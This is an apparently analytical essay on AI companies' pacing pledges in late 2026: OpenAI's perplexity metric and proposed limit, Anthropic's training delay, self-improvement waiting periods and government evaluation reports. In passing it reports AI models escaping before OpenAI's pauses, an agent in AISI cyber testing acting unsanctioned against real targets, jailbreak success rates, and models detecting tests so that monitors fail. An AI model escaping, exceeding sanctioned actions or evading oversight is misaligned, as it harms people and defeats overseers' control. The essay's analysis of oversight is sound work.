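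If two companies each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. Sacks exploited this weakness when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

Anthropic's own statements make it unclear when its promise would apply. In June it said it expected to slow or pause if its rivals did. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. These positions are compatible if he doubts that rivals will ever slow or pause, but then the June statement commits Anthropic to very little.

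One answer is that one lab should stop first. Thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma. Irving thought the danger was now so great that stopping alone was rational, and that each lab that stopped would make it easier for the others to do so. Thezvi did not yet agree, but was much less confident in disagreeing than two weeks earlier.

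Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* expresses doubt that commercial rivals will follow such an example. It contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA research, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft under pressure from Airbus.

Conditional promises can still help in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies race only because they expect the others to. A company that promises to match a rival's slowdown assures the rival that it would not be slowing down alone for long. A 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing gave companies a clearer trigger, a failed safety test, so that they would not all wait for someone else to pause first.

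### Why rivals must be able to see the condition

A company's promise to match a rival's slowdown, even if sincere, has no effect if the company cannot see whether the rival has slowed. The company cannot adjust its speed to the rival's, so the rival gains nothing by slowing down.

Suppose a lab loses 4 units by slowing down and gains 10 if its competitor slows too. The competitor has promised to match the lab's speed but relies on a report of that speed, which may be wrong. If the report is right 90 percent of the time, slowing down is worth 5 to the lab on average (90 percent of 10, minus 4). Racing is worth 1, because the competitor will slow down by mistake one time in ten. If the report is right 60 percent of the time, slowing down is worth 2 and racing is worth 4. With these invented numbers, the promise changes the lab's behaviour only if the report is right more than 70 percent of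 the time.

The report also has to arrive in time, unlike the news that OpenAI had restarted training in October, which came 22 days late.

Governments faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. As The New Indian Express recalls, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they could not detect. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped missile numbers. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

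This is why Amodei put embedded evaluators first. They can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company is doing what it claims, he said in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Their work can support a conditional promise only if rivals hear their findings and believe them. Who pays the evaluators could affect whether rivals believe them. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

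Evaluators also need something definite to check. They can confirm that a company has stopped a training run, but checking its pace requires measuring how fast it is improving its models. Limits on what goes into training, such as computing power, are easier to check, but Amodei concedes that companies may be able to get around them. A company that finds a more efficient way to train could speed up without using more chips.

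## OpenAI's published training figures and the proposed common limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested tracking progress by measuring trained models instead of what goes into training them. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published figures for how well the company's models predict text and proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain level until they can monitor their models better. Frontier labs normally guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

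### What perplexity measures

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, turn the base model into a product that follows instructions and reasons through problems. Pachocki argues that these later stages mostly draw out abilities created in pretraining, so progress in pretraining is the best guide to AI progress.

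To measure that progress, researchers take text that the base model has not seen and record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is the mathematical constant e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower is better for both. A log-perplexity of 0.91 is a perplexity of about 2.5, assuming natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure. A model that gave the right token a 40 percent chance every time would get about the same score.

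OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its internal code that it had kept out of training. The middle two columns below convert OpenAI's figures.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical chance given to the right token | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
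| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Above 45% | Recent models: major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Forecast: new capabilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki extrapolated the last row from recent progress. He wrote that he does not know what the new capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Exame (2026) points out that the range is not the limit he wants the industry to adopt.

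He also concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Thezvi adds that lower perplexity may not have caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. A score of 0.76 from a rival's model would therefore be a reason to test it carefully, but would not show that the model could solve open problems.

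### The acceleration in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures, leaving out one internal model. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which would give competing companies little time to negotiate a limit.

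How long the new rate will last depends on what caused it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing and less to automation, although AI made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform* and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, part of the drop came from catching up, which OpenAI cannot repeat.

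OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when, after an upgrade, they began solving them one after another. Pachocki fears that AI could find improvements to pretraining in the same sudden way as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably wouldn't keep up. The current curve is not evidence for this, because OpenAI says automation played only a small part in it.

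According to thezvi, the researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

The figures may also not be comparable across models, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and another into 900. Two models that predict the whole file equally well could then score 0.90 and 1.00, because the second spreads the same total uncertainty over fewer tokens. If the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for the change, the later models are better than their figures suggest, and progress before 2026 was faster than it looks. That would shrink the contrast with 2026, but it would not explain the recent drop unless OpenAI had changed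 tokenizers again.

### The proposed limit

Pachocki wants frontier developers to agree on a concrete milestone in monitoring AI and a first limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the limit until the milestone was met, and would then set further limits in the same way. He also wants shared rules to be in place by the time anyone first uses these models. The rules would cover testing the models and trying to break the arguments that they are safe.

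His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's alignment checks to become less reliable as models get better at detecting when someone is testing or training them.

The proposed limit resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the model's threshold rises steadily by itself. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would choose the limit and raise it in steps, so they could set it at the wrong level.

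The essay gives no level for the first limit, no date for agreeing on it, and no standard for how good the new monitors would have to be. It also leaves open whether each developer has to reach the milestone separately or whether one company's breakthrough would allow them all to pass the limit. In the second case, developers would need to share their safety methods, or a company could cross the limit without the new monitors.

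Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human intelligence. They also called for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They described perplexity as OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ, and wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also committed to publishing its perplexity figures over time.

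Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the second essay still does not specify an initial level for the limit, who would check compliance, what would happen to a company that broke the limit, or what role governments would have. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

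### How other developers replied

According to thezvi, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, responded by announcing that the company's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given permission to use the set, and the two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. Suleyman also promised to keep publishing Microsoft's progress on a common test.

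However, Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, is its main cloud partner and holds a licence to its models and products until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). It therefore had less to fear than a typical rival from exchanging figures with OpenAI, and it gains if OpenAI does well.

Diario TI reports that Dario Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability but wants the law to decide when developers may proceed, whereas OpenAI proposed an agreement between labs. Anthropic did not publish its own figures in the days after OpenAI's essay. Thezvi and Ajeya Cotra of METR both urged it to, but Thezvi also saw a legal obstacle because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December. Investors could also ask why the company had left such an important number out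 of its share prospectus.

Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The press coverage up to 30 November mentions no developer that had agreed to a limit.

### What the figures could do to the race

OpenAI acknowledges that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disclosing a developer's position is most dangerous when competitors learn that they are nearly level. Most of OpenAI's rivals cannot learn that from these figures, because without the test set they cannot measure their own models on the same scale.

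Microsoft's 0.819 is almost exactly as far behind the 0.76 model as that model is from the top of the forecast range. Closing Microsoft's gap to the 0.76 model would take about four and a half months at OpenAI's recent rate, or 2.7 years at the earlier rate. A company that trusts the shorter estimate might think one more training run could be enough, and hurry.

Rivals without the test set can still see how quickly OpenAI is improving. OpenAI's chart included an unreleased model, which shortened the deployment lag for that model. Rivals can also infer something about OpenAI's methods from the chart. According to thezvi, OpenAI's base models improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then improved greatly. A competitor that had moved money from pretraining to reinforcement learning now has a reason to move some of it back.

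Details from other companies strengthen the hint. Exame had reported in October that Microsoft pretrained its model on 16,000 Nvidia chips in 38 days. Any well-funded developer can now estimate roughly what it would cost to reach 0.819, at least with Microsoft's techniques.

Pachocki's forecast range of 0.68 to 0.70 may be the riskiest figure in the essay. He meant it as a warning, but an ambitious developer or its investors could read it as showing where the next big advances are. He could have warned that new capabilities were likely soon without giving a range. But the range is useful in negotiation, because developers who want a limit in force before the next surprise need some idea of how soon it might come.

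The figures could also calm the race. A regular series of perplexity scores would show roughly how fast each company is progressing, which rivals need to know before they can match a slowdown. An employee of METR who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity much better for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from more efficient training. But if a company measures its own scores on private code, rivals have to trust it to report them accurately.

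People disagree about how much OpenAI gave up by publishing its figures. Tenobrus confirmed that publishing had a real downside for the company. Nathan Calvin, who wants Anthropic to publish too, argued that the numbers can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. If Calvin is right, rivals risk less by publishing their own, but the disclosure is also weaker evidence of OpenAI's sincerity. A company whose figures show a sudden improvement has commercial reasons to publish them anyway.

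Accepting a limit would be a stronger signal. A fixed level stops the most advanced developer first, so if OpenAI is ahead in pretraining, its proposed rule would bind it before its rivals. OpenAI has not yet named a level, so nobody can tell when the rule would start to restrict it.

Eight days after OpenAI published its figures, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model over safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This timing does not show that the figures influenced the decision.

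### Could perplexity serve as a threshold?

The most serious objection, which Pachocki raises himself, is that perplexity does not capture advances made after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step, for example, makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's figure, it would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, assuming thezvi reads the chart correctly. That includes the first reasoning models and probably ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI rated "High" in biology. A developer waiting at the limit could use its spare computing power for reinforcement learning and keep making its models more dangerous. The proposal's "other measurements" would have to cover this, but Pachocki does not name them.

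A second difficulty is that perplexity has an unknown floor, because some of any text is unpredictable. Lowering log-perplexity on OpenAI's code from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only an eighth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits could become looser just as models became more dangerous.

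Companies also train on different mixtures of data. A model trained mostly on code will do better on OpenAI's test than an equally capable model trained mostly on prose, and a developer could lower a model's score by changing the mixture. OpenAI concedes that coding performance is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

As a fix, Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead of perplexity. Bits per byte divides a model's total uncertainty by the file's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens. The two models that scored 0.90 and 1.00 on the same file would then receive the same score, as they should. He added that comparisons across the industry will need different test sets, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's was a special case.

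Those sets would need to cover several kinds of text and stay secret. If a developer trained on the test, its model's score would improve without the model getting better, and a limit would then stop the developer too early. A developer trying to stay under a limit might instead be tempted to submit a weaker model than its best. Someone outside the company would therefore have to hold the test, run it and confirm which model was tested.

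Thezvi thinks the first figures need not be comparable between companies, because what matters most is how quickly each company's own models are improving. Anthropic and Google could measure this on their own private test sets and publish the results. These results would help others judge whether each company was slowing down, but could not show which of them had reached a common limit.

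## Anthropic's six-week training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He made the announcement in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he also asked Congress to make the whole industry slow down.

### What stopped and what continued

Amodei described four restrictions, which apply to different stages of a model's life.

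| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next generation of models | From November until at least January |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | The first 14 days after training |

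Anthropic kept selling its existing products and continued smaller-scale research. The postponed run had not started, so the company lost time but no finished work.

Several news reports treated the first two restrictions, the release pause and the training delay, as one. The release pause has no end date and is already costing Anthropic sales, while the training delay has a provisional end date and will cost Anthropic money later, when its next model is late. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and that this gave researchers six more weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, makes the same mistake in the headline but describes the training delay correctly in the text. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of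 advanced AI models to improve safety* keeps the two separate.

In recent months Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that pretrain models, improve them by reinforcement learning and run them for users. More than 100 others are now following, including several senior leaders of capabilities work. Nolan reports that the first group moved indefinitely. If the second group stays too, the transfers could set Anthropic back more than the six-week delay. They also make the delay harder to interpret, because a pretraining team that has just lost senior people might not have been ready to start in November anyway.

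Anthropic plans to use some of the extra time to protect the next model's weights. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and a plan to replace outside software with Anthropic's own. The company has already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also wants better training data and reinforcement learning environments, and it will assess whether a major new algorithm is safe and easy to monitor before using it in training.

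Amodei wrote that Anthropic will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This leaves the decision to Anthropic and sets no test that it has to pass. OpenAI's condition in September was more definite, because the company had to close a particular gap and then attack its own systems again. If Anthropic starts training in the first week of January, outsiders will have no standard for judging whether it started too soon.

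### A delay without an incident

Amodei called the decision proactive and wrote that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He wrote that it was not a response to any safety or security incident, or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

He had good reason to be explicit. Both of OpenAI's training pauses had followed an escape by its models, so without the denial many readers would have assumed that Anthropic was hiding an accident. People could also easily have connected the delay with rumours, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought the claims overblown or mistaken.

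If the denial is true, the delay is also better evidence of caution than OpenAI's two pauses, which followed breaches.

But Amodei's reassurance covers only the training delay. Anthropic paused releases because it had found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. A company can also get a worrying test result without having had an incident, so Amodei's wording rules out an accident but not a discovery about what the next model might be able to do.

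Amodei had a different message for competitors. He called six weeks "very substantial" because only "a few months" usually separate the American frontier companies, and Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic gave up almost half of a typical American lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Six weeks also covers more progress than it used to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress in late 2026 equals about twelve weeks in late 2025.

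In explaining why the delay was a real sacrifice, Amodei also told his rivals that the race was close and roughly when Anthropic's next big run would begin. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader is tempted to cut corners when the gap is known to be small. A rival could use the six weeks to improve its own safety without falling further behind, or to get ahead. Giving the month in advance has one advantage over OpenAI's practice in the autumn, when competitors learned of the restart 22 days late. If Anthropic also announces when training actually begins, a company that wants to match the delay can do so.

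### What the prospectus adds

In the share prospectus it filed in October, Anthropic reportedly listed a delay of more than a month as a risk factor, which is a warning to buyers about something that could reduce a company's profits and lose shareholders money. In the essay, Amodei instead offered the delay as an example for other developers and as evidence of high standards.

Both descriptions can be accurate, and the less flattering one is in some ways more useful to a sceptical rival. Under American securities law, a company is liable to investors for a materially false statement in a prospectus even if it did not mean to deceive them. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, Amodei's essay carries some legal risk too, but investors who sued over it would generally have to show intent or recklessness. A statement in the prospectus is therefore closer to the tied-hands signals that Quek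 tested, because Anthropic would pay a penalty if it were untrue.

The disclosure's strength as evidence depends on its exact wording. Companies often write risk factors as possibilities, warning that safety work "may" delay a product, and a warning like that would commit Anthropic to nothing. A statement that it had already postponed a particular training run would be a factual claim that investors could challenge in court.

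Six weeks is more than a month, so the lengths are compatible, but Anthropic filed the prospectus before the November start date. If both documents concern the same run, Anthropic had decided on the delay by October, and the essay was its second disclosure, written for a different audience. This would make it less likely that Amodei had presented a last-minute technical problem as caution. If the prospectus concerned a different delay, it provides no evidence about this one.

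Anthropic needed to be careful about this because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its initial public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, and trading began on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. Buyers would have had a serious complaint if the company had known by then that its next model would be late and had not told them.

### Why the share price proves little

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 percent, on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. Some or all of the rise may have come from index funds rather than from investors who approved of the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, added Anthropic to one of them the same day. Funds that copy an index have to buy a stock when it joins, whatever the news about the company, and their buying can push up the price.

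The timing of the rise does not show how much of it came from the essay and how much from index-fund buying. Nolan reports that the shares were up about 7 percent when the market opened, after Amodei had published. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report of $98.85 in early trading. About half of the day's gain therefore came early and half later. Either cause could have contributed to both halves, because traders who know that the funds are about to buy can buy before them, and investors may take hours to digest an essay of more than 4,000 words.

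There were other possible causes. Investors who believed the encryption rumours might have concluded that Anthropic had a very powerful model. Others might have expected the proposed law to burden competitors more than Anthropic. The price had also been moving a great deal before the essay. According to Parekh, it had fallen below the $83 offering price in the previous week and recovered to $91.88 by the last close before the essay. Scripps News reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion.

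Economists usually deal with such problems by comparing a stock's movement on the day of the news with its normal movements and with those of similar companies' stocks. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to establish how they normally move.

Even a clean measurement of the delay's effect on the share price would not show whether rivals or the public believed Amodei's reasons, which is what matters for the race. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect. It could rise because they think the delay will prevent an expensive accident, because they think a company that has to slow down must be far ahead, or because they had feared a longer delay. If delays reliably raised a company's value, they would also be weaker evidence of caution.

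### Google and OpenAI

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It was the last of four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family that Google had released since mid-October, and Google claimed it ranked first on an index of coding agents. Neon came out twelve days before Amodei's essay, so Google cannot have released it to exploit the announcement. Even if Google had learned of a delay from Anthropic's prospectus in October, it could not have trained a new frontier model in the few weeks before Neon's release.

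Google does not seem to have been slowing down, though. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) points out that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before Amodei's essay, in which he asked for a legal limit on that process. One reaction quoted by Freedom Bunker mocked the contrast between Google, which was perhaps achieving recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic, which wanted the government to stop it.

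Later on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman repeated the call for common limits and argued that people must keep their freedom and their say over what happens to humanity. OpenAI may have chosen that day in response to Anthropic's delay, but the delay did not inspire the idea of common limits, which OpenAI had first proposed on 22 November.

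Anthropic reported its own delay and asked for a law to bind the other developers, while OpenAI asked for a rule that would bind everyone, including itself, once developers had agreed on it. The only OpenAI delay in Lotz's report on the two essays came in September, after its model escaped. Coverage up to 2 December mentions no competitor that postponed a training run or a release because of Anthropic's delay.

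Two days is far too short to find out whether a rival quietly put off a training run. Outsiders would notice only when the resulting model came out late, perhaps in the summer of 2027, and only if they knew the original schedule.

In his essay, Amodei expects competitors to copy Anthropic gradually rather than out of alarm. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then "become much more interested". He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This seems plausible for a practice such as admitting outside evaluators, which a rival can adopt without falling far behind. A training delay is harder to copy, because a company that matches it gives up part of its lead, and the recruits it gains may not make up for that.

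Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that job candidates have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so other companies may misjudge what recruits care about. He also objects to the strategy as a whole, because Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to influence other companies, and doing so encourages them to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the safety practices that spread through Anthropic's example are still badly inadequate.

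### What an outside evaluator could confirm

Some investors may have learned of the November start date in October, but no other outsiders had seen it. Outsiders also could not check whether training had begun, so they had to take Anthropic's word for both the planned date and the delay. The company had some reason to want credit for caution. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and a few days later, on the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

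Anthropic is better placed than most companies to answer this doubt, because METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have evaluators inside it with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". METR had also reviewed internal data and interviewed staff for its estimate of how quickly Anthropic was progressing. The same kind of access would let an evaluator check most of what matters about the delay:

- Planning documents written before the decision would show whether Anthropic really intended to start in November.
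- Delivery records for chips and data would show whether it could have.
- Computing logs would show whether a large pretraining run had begun under another name.
- The same logs would show what the reserved chips did instead.

If Anthropic used the chips during the delay to serve paying customers or to give its existing models more reinforcement learning, it recovered part of what it lost. Smaller experiments could also improve the recipe for the postponed run, so that the model that starts training in January is better than the one that would have started in November. The six-week delay may therefore set Anthropic's progress back by less than six weeks.

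Proof that the run had been on schedule would be enough to tell the careful lab from the careless one in the earlier example.

Motives are harder to establish. An evaluator could find that the chips were ready and the date was genuine, but still not know whether Anthropic waited to protect the model, to please Congress or to calm its critics. But rivals deciding whether to slow down mainly need to know that the run has stopped. An evaluator could tell them that without revealing how the model works or how good Anthropic expects it to be.

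METR's published estimate was about the speed of research, and by 2 December neither METR nor the other two evaluators had reported on the delay. Until one of them does, the critics are right about what outsiders can see, though this doesn't mean that nobody could check.

### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

The fourth restriction concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Amodei calls the full version, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks current models cannot do this but may be able to soon. Constantin notes that Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

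Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and said it may become longer, and Parekh notes that none of Anthropic's voluntary steps is a permanent commitment.

Amodei wants a law that would impose a longer wait on every frontier company. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models for an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Safety work would again be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

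How much a wait delays the next generation depends on how useful the new model is, because researchers can keep using the old one during the wait. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one. A wait of w days then delays the next generation by w × (1 − 1/s) days, provided the research takes longer than the wait.

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
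|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The speed-ups are invented, but the pattern supports the comparison with a control rod, because a wait slows research only a little while AI contributes little to it, and slows it more as AI's contribution grows. If every generation needed the help of the one before it, and everything else took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would barely limit the pace.

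*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) makes a similar complaint. After the September essay, Häggström had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström wrote that he should have said 85 rather than 50. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that recursive self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. The longer total would be a serious amount of time for safety research, though Häggström wants a complete stop.

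Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants for everyone, as one would expect from a company in a collective action problem. The length of the wait roughly shows how much Anthropic will give up without a law. It might even give up nothing if it would have spent the first two weeks testing a new model anyway.

Opponents of the law worry more about who would run it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest developers to write the rules and keep others out, although the law would apply only to companies at the frontier.

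Either version of the wait would need a precise starting point, because developers can use a partly trained model and a company could get useful research out of it before the wait begins. Somebody also has to decide which models the wait covers. A regulator could decide this under the proposed law, but under the 14-day version Anthropic itself judges whether a new model advances the frontier.

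## How governments announce thresholds, test results and slowdowns

Nobody independent had reported on Anthropic's training delay, so outsiders had to take the company's word for it. Government institutes could provide such reports. They test many frontier models and sell none, but each belongs to a state that wants its own industry to do well. People who might be attacked can use a test result as a warning, while politicians can use the same result to judge which country is ahead.

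### The UK institute

AISI decided early on to publish only some of its results. Its 2024 policy, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, excluded proprietary, sensitive or national security information from publication and kept AISI's methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that AISI meant its results to give early warning of risks, not to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe".

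When AISI published its first results that May, it declined to name the models or the companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. By the end of the year it was naming some of them, including OpenAI's o1. In December 2025 it again withheld names in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, writing that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It reported that of two unnamed models released six months apart, one had taken about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. This showed readers how much safeguards can differ without revealing to competitors whose were better.

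Until then AISI had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explained that the public needed the evidence too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also gives a more self-interested reason, to highlight the "world‑leading technical work" of its own institute.

In 2026 AISI again published results for named models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It explained the limits of both good and bad results. When Mythos failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI also expected Mythos to score higher with a larger computing budget.

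Unlike most companies' threshold announcements, the Mythos report ended with practical advice, such as installing security updates, controlling access and keeping thorough logs.

Not every headline kept the careful wording. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented the results as cause for alarm. Quinn, writing for the Scottish technology site Digit, thought it was too early to judge, because AISI could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Both articles emphasized points that AISI had made.

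On 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI disclosed this itself and asked readers to interpret it "with caution and nuance". Publishing its own mistakes gives people some reason to trust AISI when it reports on those of others, although a company in the same position would also have asked for a cautious reading.

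### American reports on Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has a more openly competitive task. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and to assess the state of international AI competition.

In September 2025 CAISI released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The announcement quoted Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, who called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". One serious safety finding was that, when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. But CAISI listed this alongside findings about price, popularity and Chinese Communist Party narratives,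 in an announcement that celebrated American dominance, so a Chinese engineer who ought to fix the weakness could easily dismiss it as propaganda.

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro contains no such quotation and no safeguards test. CAISI measured only the model's capabilities and cost, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

To get this figure, CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each benchmark task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then fitted these values to the results and rescaled them so that each additional 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would have a more than 90 percent chance of solving a task that V4 solves half the time. CAISI put V4 eight months behind American models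 because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

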